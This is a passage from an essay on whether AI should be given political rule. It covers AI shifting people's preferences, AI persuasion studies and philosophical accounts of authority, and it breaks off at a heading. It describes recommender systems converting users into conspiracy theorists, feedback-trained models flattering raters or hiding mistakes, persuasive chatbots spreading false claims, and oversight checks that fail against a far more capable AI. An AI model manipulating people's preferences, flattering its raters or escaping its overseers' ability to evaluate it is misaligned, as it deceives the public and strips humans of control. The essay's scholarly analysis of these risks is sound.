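How much of the 30-point difference is due to better policy, and how much to changed preferences, depends on which change we count first. If we start with the policy, moving from A to B loses 20 points by the original preferences, and the change in preferences then adds 50. B looks like a bad policy that people were persuaded to like. If we start with the change in preferences, A's score falls from 60 to 30, and moving to B then adds 60, so B looks like a great improvement. Both calculations are correct, and choosing between them means choosing whose preferences should measure the policy.

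The scores don't show whether the change was sinister, either. A ban on smoking in pubs could produce the same four numbers if smokers hated it at first but later preferred to keep it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the same point about their own examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The same mathematics can describe an influence that seems objectionable or one that seems welcome, depending on the story that goes with it.

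### Which preferences should count

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, in which the AI meets a series of situations, chooses an action in each and collects a reward. A single fixed reward function represents what people want. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Slightly simplified, its total reward over H steps is

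R_θ(s₁, a₁) + R_θ(s₂, a₂) + … + R_θ(s_H, a_H)

where s is the situation and a the action. The sum has no definite value until someone decides which θ to use at each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The choice between A and B is ambiguous in this sense, because each policy wins in one column of the table.

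They compare eight ways of choosing θ. One is to judge each moment by the preferences people have at that moment. Video recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time do roughly this. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points when it shows him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. It breaks even after the second and is ahead after the third, so if it has time to show him at least three, its best plan is to convert him.

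Policy B could overtake Policy A in the same way. If preferences shifted after one five-year term, B would score 40 in the first term and 90 in each later one, while A would score 60 every time. A would lead after one term, but B would lead by 130 to 120 after two. An elected government would have to face the voters while B was still at 40 and might well lose, but a ruler that never faced elections could keep B in place until preferences shifted.

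Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two possible sets of preferences, where a change from one to the other can't be reversed. They prove that a system that looks far enough ahead will always cause the change if the best long-run average score is higher with it than without it (90 rather than 60, for example). Making the system look less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this, because some kinds of influence raise the score immediately. Clickbait gets attention right away but loses trust later, and a government can do much the same with a tax cut just before an election.

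Judging everything by people's original preferences favours A and seems to remove the motive for propaganda. But a ruler that served the preferences of 1900 would have denied most women the vote for as long as it ruled. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will work to keep him one. This standard can also give a ruler a reason to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. An AI serving that ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it. Schools raise another problem, because a five-year-old has no original preference about pensions.

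We often defend education by appealing to people's later preferences, since few adults resent having had to learn to read. But by this standard B wins, and so would almost any policy with a successful enough campaign. Carroll and colleagues think training language models on human feedback resembles this standard, because people judge an answer after they have read it. The model can therefore do well by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

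Perhaps the ruler should follow informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The advantage of this standard is that a propagandist can't meet it just by winning people over. But someone has to decide what counts as being well informed and reasoning well, and those decisions are partly value judgements. Nobody can learn everything relevant to pensions, so someone also has to predict what fully informed citizens would want. If the AI makes that prediction, it supplies the standard citizens are supposed to judge it by. Serving the would-be poet's informed preferences could also still change him into someone who no longer had them.

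The remaining approach is to limit how a ruler may change preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider forbidding the AI to alter how people's preferences would have developed without it, but in most of their examples this prevents the AI from acting. They also propose a more flexible rule that lets the AI act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as inaction. If A is what happens without the AI, this rule excludes B, because the original preferences rate B at 40 and A at 60. It would exclude the smoking ban for the same reason. A government also has no obvious equivalent of inaction. If it stops setting the school curriculum, someone else will decide what children are taught.

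Limits on methods seem more practical. A ruler might be allowed to argue openly but not to deceive, threaten or silence anyone. Most democracies try to do something like this. Such limits would rule out the worst versions of B but still allow a campaign of true, carefully selected facts, which could change opinion a great deal.

Carroll and colleagues stay cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose preferences are changing, usually in acceptable ways, without any theory of how to do it, and AI assistants may learn to do the same. That seems right for an assistant. But a ruler with final authority, unlike a friend, doesn't risk losing the relationship by giving bad help.

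### The fox and the grapes

A ruler can also change what people want by taking options away, without persuading anybody. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls preferences that adjust to what is possible adaptive preferences, and thinks the adjustment happens without the fox's awareness. The fable is a problem for utilitarians who measure welfare by whether people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone bars him from the vineyard, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them. Elster therefore asks why satisfying wants should be the test of justice when the process that shaped those wants may already have determined what people would choose.

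The foreword to a later edition discusses the extreme case, in which preferences adapt to any policy. Every policy would then satisfy them, so the goal of satisfying preferences would no longer help a government choose between policies. Real preferences don't adapt that far, but after forty years of a pension age of 70, many bricklayers might sincerely say they would be bored at home at 66.

Elster objects to how such preferences form. His account does not refer to an objective notion of wellbeing, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out. The economist Amartya Sen worried more about what people come to accept. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows. A government that relied on those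 answers would have sent its doctors to the widowers, although the widows were generally more deprived.

Sen's alternative was to look at people's capabilities, or what they are actually able to do and be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) defends a list of central capabilities and acknowledges that it goes against many people's preferences. The list includes things that men have often refused to grant women, and some that many women haven't wanted for themselves. She tries to avoid paternalism by asking governments to provide each capability without making anyone use it, so a woman who is able to vote, own property and leave her husband may choose to do none of these.

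This helps with the pension example. A version of B that let anyone retire at 67 on a smaller pension would be much less troubling than one that abolished the option and then taught people not to miss it. Under the first version, citizens who changed their minds could still retire at 67. But somebody has to write the list of capabilities, and if the ruler writes it, the ruler again chooses the standard. Nussbaum's list also can't determine exactly how generous the smaller pension should be.

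Changing what you want to fit your circumstances isn't always a loss. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming hasn't deceived herself. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that we can tell the good ones from the bad by how the person herself appraises them. This test is sensible for the swimmer, because no one with a stake in her answer caused the change. It is less useful when the government that changed a preference has also spent twenty years influencing how people appraise it.

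### How far AI can move political opinions

All this matters more because AI can influence what people think. Two large studies published in December 2025 found that a short conversation with an AI can have a considerable effect.

In the larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations, which averaged nine minutes, shifted participants' agreement with a policy by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people initially opposed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

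In the other study, chatbots argued for candidates in three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (AIhub, 2026) reports results for more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that about a third of the effect lasted a month.

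The models persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, or what looked like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim a model made was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the Canadian experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the rise was only 2.5 points.

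Models that made more claims also made more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues' models averaged 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions they averaged 22.1, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, so the number of false claims per conversation rose from about one to six or seven. The falsehoods were probably a side effect, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the election experiments, the researchers told the chatbots to stick to facts, but according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

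Human campaigners persuade people too, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with expert persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, and professional canvassers by 5.9. Its main advantage seems to have been speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

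Participants were poor judges of the accuracy of what they were told. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. This counts against relying on citizens alone to enforce a ban on deception.

But most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be no effect. So a single conversation is a weak way to change what a nation wants. A government, however, would have many conversations with each citizen, some as early as primary school. If ten conversations each left an effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, the total would be 19 points. The total may well be lower, because the people who are easiest to persuade may change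 their minds first.

A ruler may also care more about what people do than about what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying information worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised. Opinion polls alone could therefore miss an AI government's influence on what people do.

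All these people were in paid studies, and most of them might close the window if a chatbot brought up asylum policy uninvited. The experiments show what AI can do once it has people's attention. A government can get that attention more easily than a campaign can, because people have to deal with it to renew a passport or claim a pension.

### Suggestions that feel like one's own words

AI writing assistants can shift people's political opinions without those people agreeing to a political conversation. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, asked people to write about public issues, including the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, while an AI suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, across two experiments with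 2,582 participants, people's opinions had moved towards the side the suggestions favoured. Most of them hadn't noticed that the suggestions were biased.

The finished study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, gives reason to doubt that transparency will be enough. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that neither warning people beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift. The suggestions also moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers attribute this to people having in effect written the opinion themselves when they accept a suggestion. One of them, Mor Naaman, said of an earlier version of the experiment that writing with the assistant doesn't feel like being persuaded, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift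 your opinions* (2023).

An AI government could bring about Policy B without anyone, including the AI, having chosen it. If its forms, letters and tutoring software all ran on a model whose output slightly favored long working lives, citizens who used them every day might come to favor long working lives too.

### Parents and governments do it too

One reply is that people have never formed their preferences in isolation. Parents take children to church or to football, schools teach them whom to admire, and governments run campaigns against smoking. Nobody would have preferences worth respecting without years of such influence. If shaping what people want disqualifies an AI from ruling, it seems to disqualify every human government as well.

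Governments can change what people want. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new school textbooks in different provinces at different times, so economists could compare students who had used the old and new versions. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) found that the new textbooks had made students more favourable to China's system of government and more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) found that former East Germans wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did, and estimated that the gap would take one or two generations to close. Yet forty years of communist schools and newspapers hadn't made East Germans content with the regime. In their first free election, in March 1990, only about one in six voted for the former ruling party.

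The reply is therefore right that influence alone can't be the objection. A government can't avoid influencing people, and an AI might do it more honestly than many politicians. Some of the models in the 2026 persuasion experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders. Ordinary influence is tolerable largely because it has competition and comes to an end. Children meet other people's parents and eventually leave home. Newspapers can mock a government's textbooks, and a new government can rewrite them.

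Whether AI rule would be different depends on how much of this it would remove. There is fairly weak evidence so far that personal tailoring makes AI more persuasive, though it is the feature people often fear most. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, giving the AI information about the person made it only 0.43 points more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The question isn't settled, because a system that had interacted with someone since childhood would have far more information about them than these researchers had about their participants.

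Scale is a more serious concern, although the difference between an AI and a canvasser is one of degree, if a large one. A canvasser can talk to one household at a time, but an AI can talk to everyone in the country at once, at the speed that gave it the advantage over the debaters.

A single source makes the effects of scale worse. The biases of different assistants partly cancel out, but if everyone uses the same one, its biases push them all in the same direction, and even a small push can decide a close vote. Naaman told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 study that even if every campaign had equal access to the best AI, its suppliers could still tilt the outcome by deciding which positions it will argue for, and an AI government would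 be both a supplier and a campaigner.

The loss of rival voices matters most. The experiments mostly compared an AI's arguments with an unrelated conversation, but in real politics someone is usually arguing the other side. Opponents can also discredit the speaker. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT's attempts to correct people's mistakes about economics and found that it persuaded them less when they believed it was politically biased. If an AI ruler controlled the schools, the media and the writing tools, there might be nobody able to point out its bias. One-party states have tried to arrange this before, but they needed large numbers of censors and teachers, who could lose faith in the job, and an AI wouldn't need them.

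Supporters of AI rule could accept safeguards against the AI changing what people want. Independent statisticians could record people's preferences before a policy begins, then score the policy by both those preferences and later ones. Some schools and newspapers could stay outside the AI's influence, which would also give researchers a comparison group. Rival AIs could argue against the government's AI. These measures would make the test of the government's performance more independent of its influence, closer to judging a taxi company by how many broken legs its cars cause.

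These safeguards wouldn't show whether the old preferences or the new ones were better, but they would let citizens see that their preferences had changed and argue about the change while they could still reverse it. If people had ceded rule, the safeguards would last only as long as the AI chose to keep them. Citizens might then be glad they had handed over power, either because the AI governed well or because it had changed what they wanted, and they couldn't tell which from a survey showing strong support for AI rule.

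## Ask whether being better gives a right to rule

Suppose an AI passes every test so far. Its policies reduce poverty and disease, independent statisticians confirm the results, and citizens judge those results by values the AI hasn't influenced. Premise 4 is then true, and everybody knows it. People might still have no obligation to obey the AI. A woman who is good with money may know better than her neighbour how he should spend his wages, but she has no right to fine him for ignoring her advice.

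An argument that knowing better gives someone a right to give orders needs a further premise connecting the two. Philosophers disagree about what that premise is, and some of their answers are much more favourable to AI than others.

### Being right and being boss

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher follows Estlund in setting out the argument for rule by the wise in three steps. First, some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them. Second, some people are better than others at finding those outcomes. Third, a government is more likely to be legitimate when these people hold most or all of the power. Many democrats attack the second step by denying that anyone could identify the wise. Estlund accepts the first two steps but rejects the third.

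The expert/boss fallacy is the belief that the third step, from knowing best to having a right to rule, follows automatically. In Cato Unbound, Estlund considers the obvious principle that would justify this step: whoever actually knows best may make and enforce laws. On that principle, Catholics would have a right to rule if they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether they were. Estlund finds this implausible, and adds that the principle is no better if we replace the Catholics with economists. The same problem arises with AI, since an AI strong enough to enforce its laws could also be the only judge of whether it knew best.

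Estlund thinks Catholics would have no right to rule even if they were correct, so a defender of AI rule can't dismiss the example by saying that people doubt Catholicism but have all seen the AI's record. He proposes that expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of views that are neither crazy nor vicious, including many mistaken ones. He calls these views "reasonable" in that essay and "qualified" in *Democratic Authority*, where a single qualified objection defeats a claim to rule. A devout citizen might think that the AI gives too little weight to religion. Even if she is wrong, her doubt could defeat the AI's claim to rule, as long as a sane and decent person could share it.

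How demanding this requirement is depends on who counts as qualified. Someone who denies that a machine counts ballots more accurately than tired volunteers may be ignoring the evidence, so his objection probably wouldn't count. The requirement might let machines have authority over many factual questions. A claim to better moral judgement would be much harder to defend, because a sane and decent person can doubt the way any ruler weighs rest against solvency. Estlund suspects that no claim to superior political wisdom would meet the requirement.

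Mulligan replies that objections like Estlund's also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Plato, who was neither crazy nor vicious, rejected democracy. Estlund can say that democracy doesn't rank anyone's judgement above anyone else's, so there is no ranking for reasonable people to reject. That helps, but it assumes that equal votes are a default that needs no defence, which is part of what Plato disputed. If Mulligan is right, the requirement gives us no reason to prefer a parliament to an AI. It also gives the AI no right to rule, because it counts against every government, including one run by an AI.

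### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority is much more favorable to AI. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authorities exist to serve the people subject to them. His normal justification thesis is roughly that someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their orders than by deciding for yourself. For example, people already have reason to avoid dangerous medicines. If they do so more reliably by obeying a regulator than by reading the research, the regulator has authority over them.

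The orders can do good only if they replace people's own judgement. A citizen might be right 80 per cent of the time about which medicines are safe, and a regulator 95 per cent. If she obeys only when she agrees, she does what she would have done anyway and stays at 80 per cent. She reaches 95 per cent only by obeying even when she thinks the regulator is wrong.

In later work Raz added a second condition, that acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. An AI might choose spouses better than people do, but most people would still want to choose their own.

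A driverless car easily meets both conditions. Its passenger already has reason not to hit anyone, the software is better at avoiding it, and steering for herself is hardly more important than a pedestrian's safety. In medicine, whether the conditions are met depends on the question. Nobody gains anything by personally deciding whether a lump is malignant, so the patient should accept the better diagnosis. But if she has to choose between eight good months of life and fourteen bad ones, it matters that she makes the choice herself.

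Government involves both kinds of question. On Raz's theory, an AI that set safe doses for medicines and load limits for bridges would have authority if people did better by obeying it. So would an AI that decided which side of the road to drive on, where the main thing is that everyone drives on the same side. An AI is less likely to have authority over whether the country has an official religion, or what schools teach about its past wars.

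Raz also thought that authority varies from person to person. A government may have authority over most people on which drugs are safe, but not over an expert pharmacologist. His theory therefore usually gives governments less authority than they claim. But this limit wouldn't apply to an AI that knew more than the pharmacologist, and if the AI knew more than everyone about everything, only the value of deciding for oneself would still limit its authority.

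That value is hard to apply to politics, because no citizen sets the pension age for herself. She has one vote among millions and often must accept what others chose. Raz's second condition protects democracy only if a people can have an interest in deciding for itself, as a person has an interest in choosing a spouse.

### Objections that were about people

Many familiar objections to rule by the wise are objections to the people who would rule. Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular of these objections don't apply to an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any person or group of people.

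Estlund's demographic objection is that educated people may share traits that distort their judgement. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, labels this kind of objection "technocrats are people, too". An AI has no property to protect and needs no job after leaving politics. But it can pick up a class's prejudices from what its members have written, so replacing human rulers with an AI weakens the objection without removing it. The objection may also apply to democracy. Gibbons, in *Are there demographic objections to democracy*, argues that the reasoning behind it generalises. For example, voters tend to be older than non-voters, and age affects what people think about pensions.

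Another objection is that rule by the wise is insulting. If graduates had two votes each, the law would treat everyone else's judgement as worth half as much. But an AI ruler would put all humans on the same level, and few people feel insulted that a calculator is better at arithmetic. Sætra points out that in an AI technocracy everyone would be equally free to join the moral debate about society's direction, and equally excluded from making policy.

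Lechterman warns that this threatens one of the main defences of democracy. Many philosophers value democracy as part of social equality, because giving some people more power suggests that they are wiser or worthier than others. But the algocrat he imagines isn't a person, doesn't live among us and demands no privileges. If it governed dramatically better, democracy could be obsolete, because people who value democracy for equality might have no more reason to keep it than people who value it only for its results.

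This depends on nobody controlling the AI. Danaher considers the reply that the elite who design the algorithms are the real rulers, and answers that this would only turn the problem back into epistocracy. If a company or a ministry can adjust the AI, its staff have more power than other citizens, and the objection from equality applies again. If nobody can adjust it, no human ranks above any other, but no human can correct the AI either. Citizens could also control it together, through a procedure that gave each an equal say. That would satisfy the egalitarian, but it would be a democracy with the AI as a very capable official, so the citizens wouldn't have ceded rule.

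### Living under something stronger

Niko Kolodny's *Rule Over None* (2014) defends democracy by appealing to the relations between citizens. He argues that people have a claim not to be anyone's social inferiors, and that equal influence over political decisions helps to satisfy it. A volcano has enormous power over a village without making the villagers its inferiors. The same might be true of an AI ruler, depending partly on how people deal with it. If citizens had to petition it for housing, explain themselves to it and keep its good opinion, they could hardly regard it as a force of nature. They would be subordinate because they needed its favour, whether or not it had any privileges.

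Democracy doesn't put people fully in charge of their own lives either. Estlund calls the hope that democracy can keep people from being ruled against their will a kind of Holy Grail, which he thinks is "safely hidden". He extends the point to theories based on a right to equal power or a right against social hierarchy. A woman who votes against a higher pension age and loses still has to work longer because other people wanted her to. Defenders of democracy can honestly offer her as much influence as anyone else has and the chance to help reverse the decision later, but not control over the outcome.

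Philip Pettit's objection to unaccountable rulers applies almost unchanged to machines, because it concerns power rather than status. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent AI governor would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest what it did.

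However, an AI might also free people from other masters. A wife is at her husband's mercy if he controls all the money, and a worker is at his boss's mercy if the boss can sack him on a whim. An AI that protected both of them would end a lot of domination, but it would also put everyone under a single power. A republican would have to weigh one against the other. The main reason to fear the single power more is that courts and police can help the wife and the worker, but nobody could help either of them against the AI.

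In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Cristina Lafont worries about blind deference, which means obeying decisions that one can neither check nor influence. Most deference isn't blind. A voter who knows nothing about monetary policy can leave interest rates to the central bank without deferring blindly, because she can see prices rising and complain to her representative. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws on Lafont to argue that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation within a community of relative equals. If people believed an AI was superintelligent, they would authorise it unconditionally, because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement.

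People can defer blindly even when they have the formal power to object. According to *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, software in Poland recommends how to allocate resources to maximise employment, and the clerks responsible for reviewing its recommendations question fewer than one in a hundred. That figure doesn't prove blind deference, because clerks would also rarely question a system that was nearly always right. A ministry could test whether the review offers any real protection by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many the clerks catch.

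The main rival to all these views is Alexander's view that the state is a service provider, which is most persuasive for people whom democracy serves badly. A mother in a district where the tap water is brown and the police don't come might gain a great deal from AI rule and would give up only one vote among millions. It would be strange to tell her to refuse for the sake of her equal standing when the state plainly isn't treating her as an equal now.

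But an ordinary water company doesn't set the legal standard for clean water, and it can't imprison its customers. A provider with those powers could let its service decline without losing customers. The mother with the brown taps, who already knows what it is like to depend on a provider that ignores her, would then need some way to replace it.

### What a people would lose

Although Donahue rejects the popular objections, he thinks epistocracy is fundamentally flawed, whoever or whatever rules. He argues that no form of it gives people an adequate opportunity to develop a collective record of meaningful moral achievement. Individuals could still be brave and generous under an AI, but their country would no longer do anything that deserved moral credit. Donahue calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection.

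The abolition of slavery is a good test of this objection. In 1833 the British parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire, after decades of petitions, boycotts and revolts by enslaved people. If an AI had imposed abolition in 1733, the law would have been just as good, but the British could have taken no credit for it. Yet a century of freedom would have been worth far more to the enslaved than Britain's moral record, so an opportunity for achievement can't justify leaving people enslaved until their rulers improve. The objection is stronger where nobody suffers terribly while the public decides, as when a country chooses how to look after its old people. It could therefore support leaving such decisions to citizens even if an AI had the power to prevent famines.

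Lechterman discusses a related idea, that democracy lets people see their social world as something they have made. Even if an AI served everyone's interests, people wouldn't have made the laws themselves, and they might reasonably feel alienated from the result. He finds it unclear how much this matters, and thinks many people would accept it in exchange for dramatically less injustice. Sætra doubts a similar claim, that people need politics to thrive, and asks how politically active they are today. It's a fair question, since most citizens would notice little difference in their daily lives. But people can be worse off for losing something they rarely use, as someone who has never gone abroad would be if the government took away her passport.

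### Reasons that people can follow

Citizens can contest a decision only if they understand it well enough to see where it might be wrong. Danaher therefore sees the threat of algocracy, or rule by algorithms, in systems whose workings are beyond human understanding. He distinguishes this opacity from the more familiar complaint that systems collect people's data in secret. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both, which threatens legitimacy even if the algorithms produce better decisions.

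Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. Software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, so very different products lie side by side. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, and the system is efficient, but they need the software to plot their route. He fears that governments could end up in the same position by adopting one useful system after another.

Danaher thinks that if tax software selects people for investigation, they need to know more than that it picks likely evaders. They must be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, because the state is coercing them. But trade secrets, machine learning and the way new programs build on old ones all make this difficult. He still doesn't recommend removing the systems. Software can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and if its builders are careful, it may treat minorities more fairly than officials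 with unconscious biases do.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. A minister who won't explain why she closed a hospital wrongs its patients because she owes them an explanation. Algorithms don't seem to have obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and that critics need a new account of why algocracy is illegitimate.

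The people who put an algorithm in charge may still have their obligations. A council that owes a family its reasons for refusing them a home still owes those reasons when software makes the decision. Even good reasons may not be enough. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) distinguishes what the powerful decided from how they decided it and whether they had the authority to decide, and justifying the decision addresses only the first. Under permanent AI rule, however, the people who installed the AI would eventually die. If the AI itself owed nobody an explanation, citizens would then have no one to demand one from.

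Sætra thinks an AI can govern acceptably even if nobody understands it. He imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it significantly outperforms human experts, nobody has found a major error, and nobody can work out how it reasons. His argument for using the box has three premises: politics must first find a society's fundamental values and judge policies by them; the society should adopt the policies that do best on that test; and AI is better than people at finding such policies in certain areas. He admits that the third isn't true yet.

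Sætra concludes that objections about participation, legitimacy, machine morality, transparency and accountability don't defeat this argument, as long as people control society's fundamental goals and have mechanisms for control and backup. He is therefore defending delegation, because a society with those safeguards could stop using the box.

Rost doubts that such safeguards would keep working if the AI became far more capable than its overseers. Central banks have to publish their reasoning and justify it to legislators, and their leaders can lose their jobs. These three checks are fairly independent. Legislators who can't follow the bank's economic model can still see that it has missed its inflation target, and can appoint someone else. But all three checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge how the institution is performing, so Rost expects them to fail together once people can't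 do that for an AI. If each check misses a serious abuse 20 per cent of the time, all three would miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time if they were independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they always failed together.

Rost supposes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. Even so, people couldn't tell how well it was doing. They might try to judge it by results, but perhaps only the AI could tell whether a statistic still measured what they cared about. Rost thinks this also weakens Raz's case for AI authority, since people need some way to confirm that they do better by obeying.

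Rost may underestimate what people could check. He argues that an AI limited to reasoning humans can follow would lose its advantage. But an AI could discover a policy by methods nobody understands and then justify it with an argument anyone can follow, just as mathematicians can check proofs they could not have found. Some good policies would have no such argument, and people would have to reject those or take them on trust. Other AIs might also help with the checking. Rost considers a single AI but allows that several with different objectives could check one another. How much they helped would depend on whether they made different mistakes, and today's models often make the same ones.

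### Who would owe the duty

A driver might have a duty to use better software because driving herself exposes pedestrians to a risk they didn't choose. If the software would make that risk much smaller, she owes it to them to use it. The pedestrians give up nothing, because they never had any say in how she steered.

In a democracy, most of the people at risk from bad decisions also have a share in making them. If citizens gave up rule to protect one another, they would also be taking away one another's share in those decisions. The closest equivalents of the pedestrians are children, foreigners and future generations, who bear the consequences without having a vote. A country that floods its neighbour by mismanaging a dam has wronged people who had no say, and it may have a duty to let a better operator run the dam, though that would still be a duty to delegate only one task.

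In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. If so, voters have a duty not to impose incompetent decisions on each other. But a defendant has a right only to a competent jury, not the best possible one. Similarly, a parliament could be competent enough to govern even if an AI would do better.

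A duty to let AI rule therefore depends on the much stronger premise that people must make their collective decisions by whatever method gives the best results, even when another method is adequate and even if they lose the final say. If people could get equally good results by delegating decisions to AI while keeping the power to stop it, even this premise would support only delegation. The premise would also be hard to confine to politics. Parents' decisions affect their children at least as much as pension laws do, so anyone who accepted it would have trouble explaining why families needn't hand child-rearing over to AI as well.

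It is also unclear who could carry out the duty. No individual can hand a country's government to AI, so a citizen could at most have a duty to vote for doing so. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature can't transfer its lawmaking power, because it holds that power only on behalf of the people. A referendum might get around this, but the losing side would not have agreed to the transfer.

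If 40 million people voted and 60 per cent chose to cede rule to an AI, 16 million would have voted against it. Majorities bind minorities all the time, but part of a minority's reason to accept defeat is that it can try again. This vote would take that chance away. If the AI ruled everywhere, the dissenters also couldn't show their refusal by leaving. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory, comparing them to a man carried onto a ship while asleep who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

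People born after a vote to cede rule to AI would have had no say in it. Existing constitutions also bind people who never voted on them, and some contain clauses that no legislature may change. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. But that clause protects the power of later Germans to govern themselves, and another article allows the German people to adopt a new constitution. Ceding rule to AI would leave later generations without the power to govern themselves or to adopt a new constitution.

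An AI that lacked authority might still be allowed to use force in some cases. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate authority from coercion in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, which is about who should decide the values that companies build into AI. One objection to leaving this to experts is that it would give some people illegitimate authority over others. Another is that it would subject people to illegitimate coercion, and Steingrüber and Baum find this one more promising. Anyone may stop a murderer, even without a right to the murderer's obedience. An AI that only prevented genocide might therefore need no consent from dissenters. Forcing them to pay for its preferred pension scheme would be much harder to justify.

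Emergencies might also justify giving AI more authority than ordinary times do. Rost recalls that the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority, but only for six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. A comparable emergency power for AI would have to end on a fixed date, and people would need a way to make sure it did.

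### What people say they want

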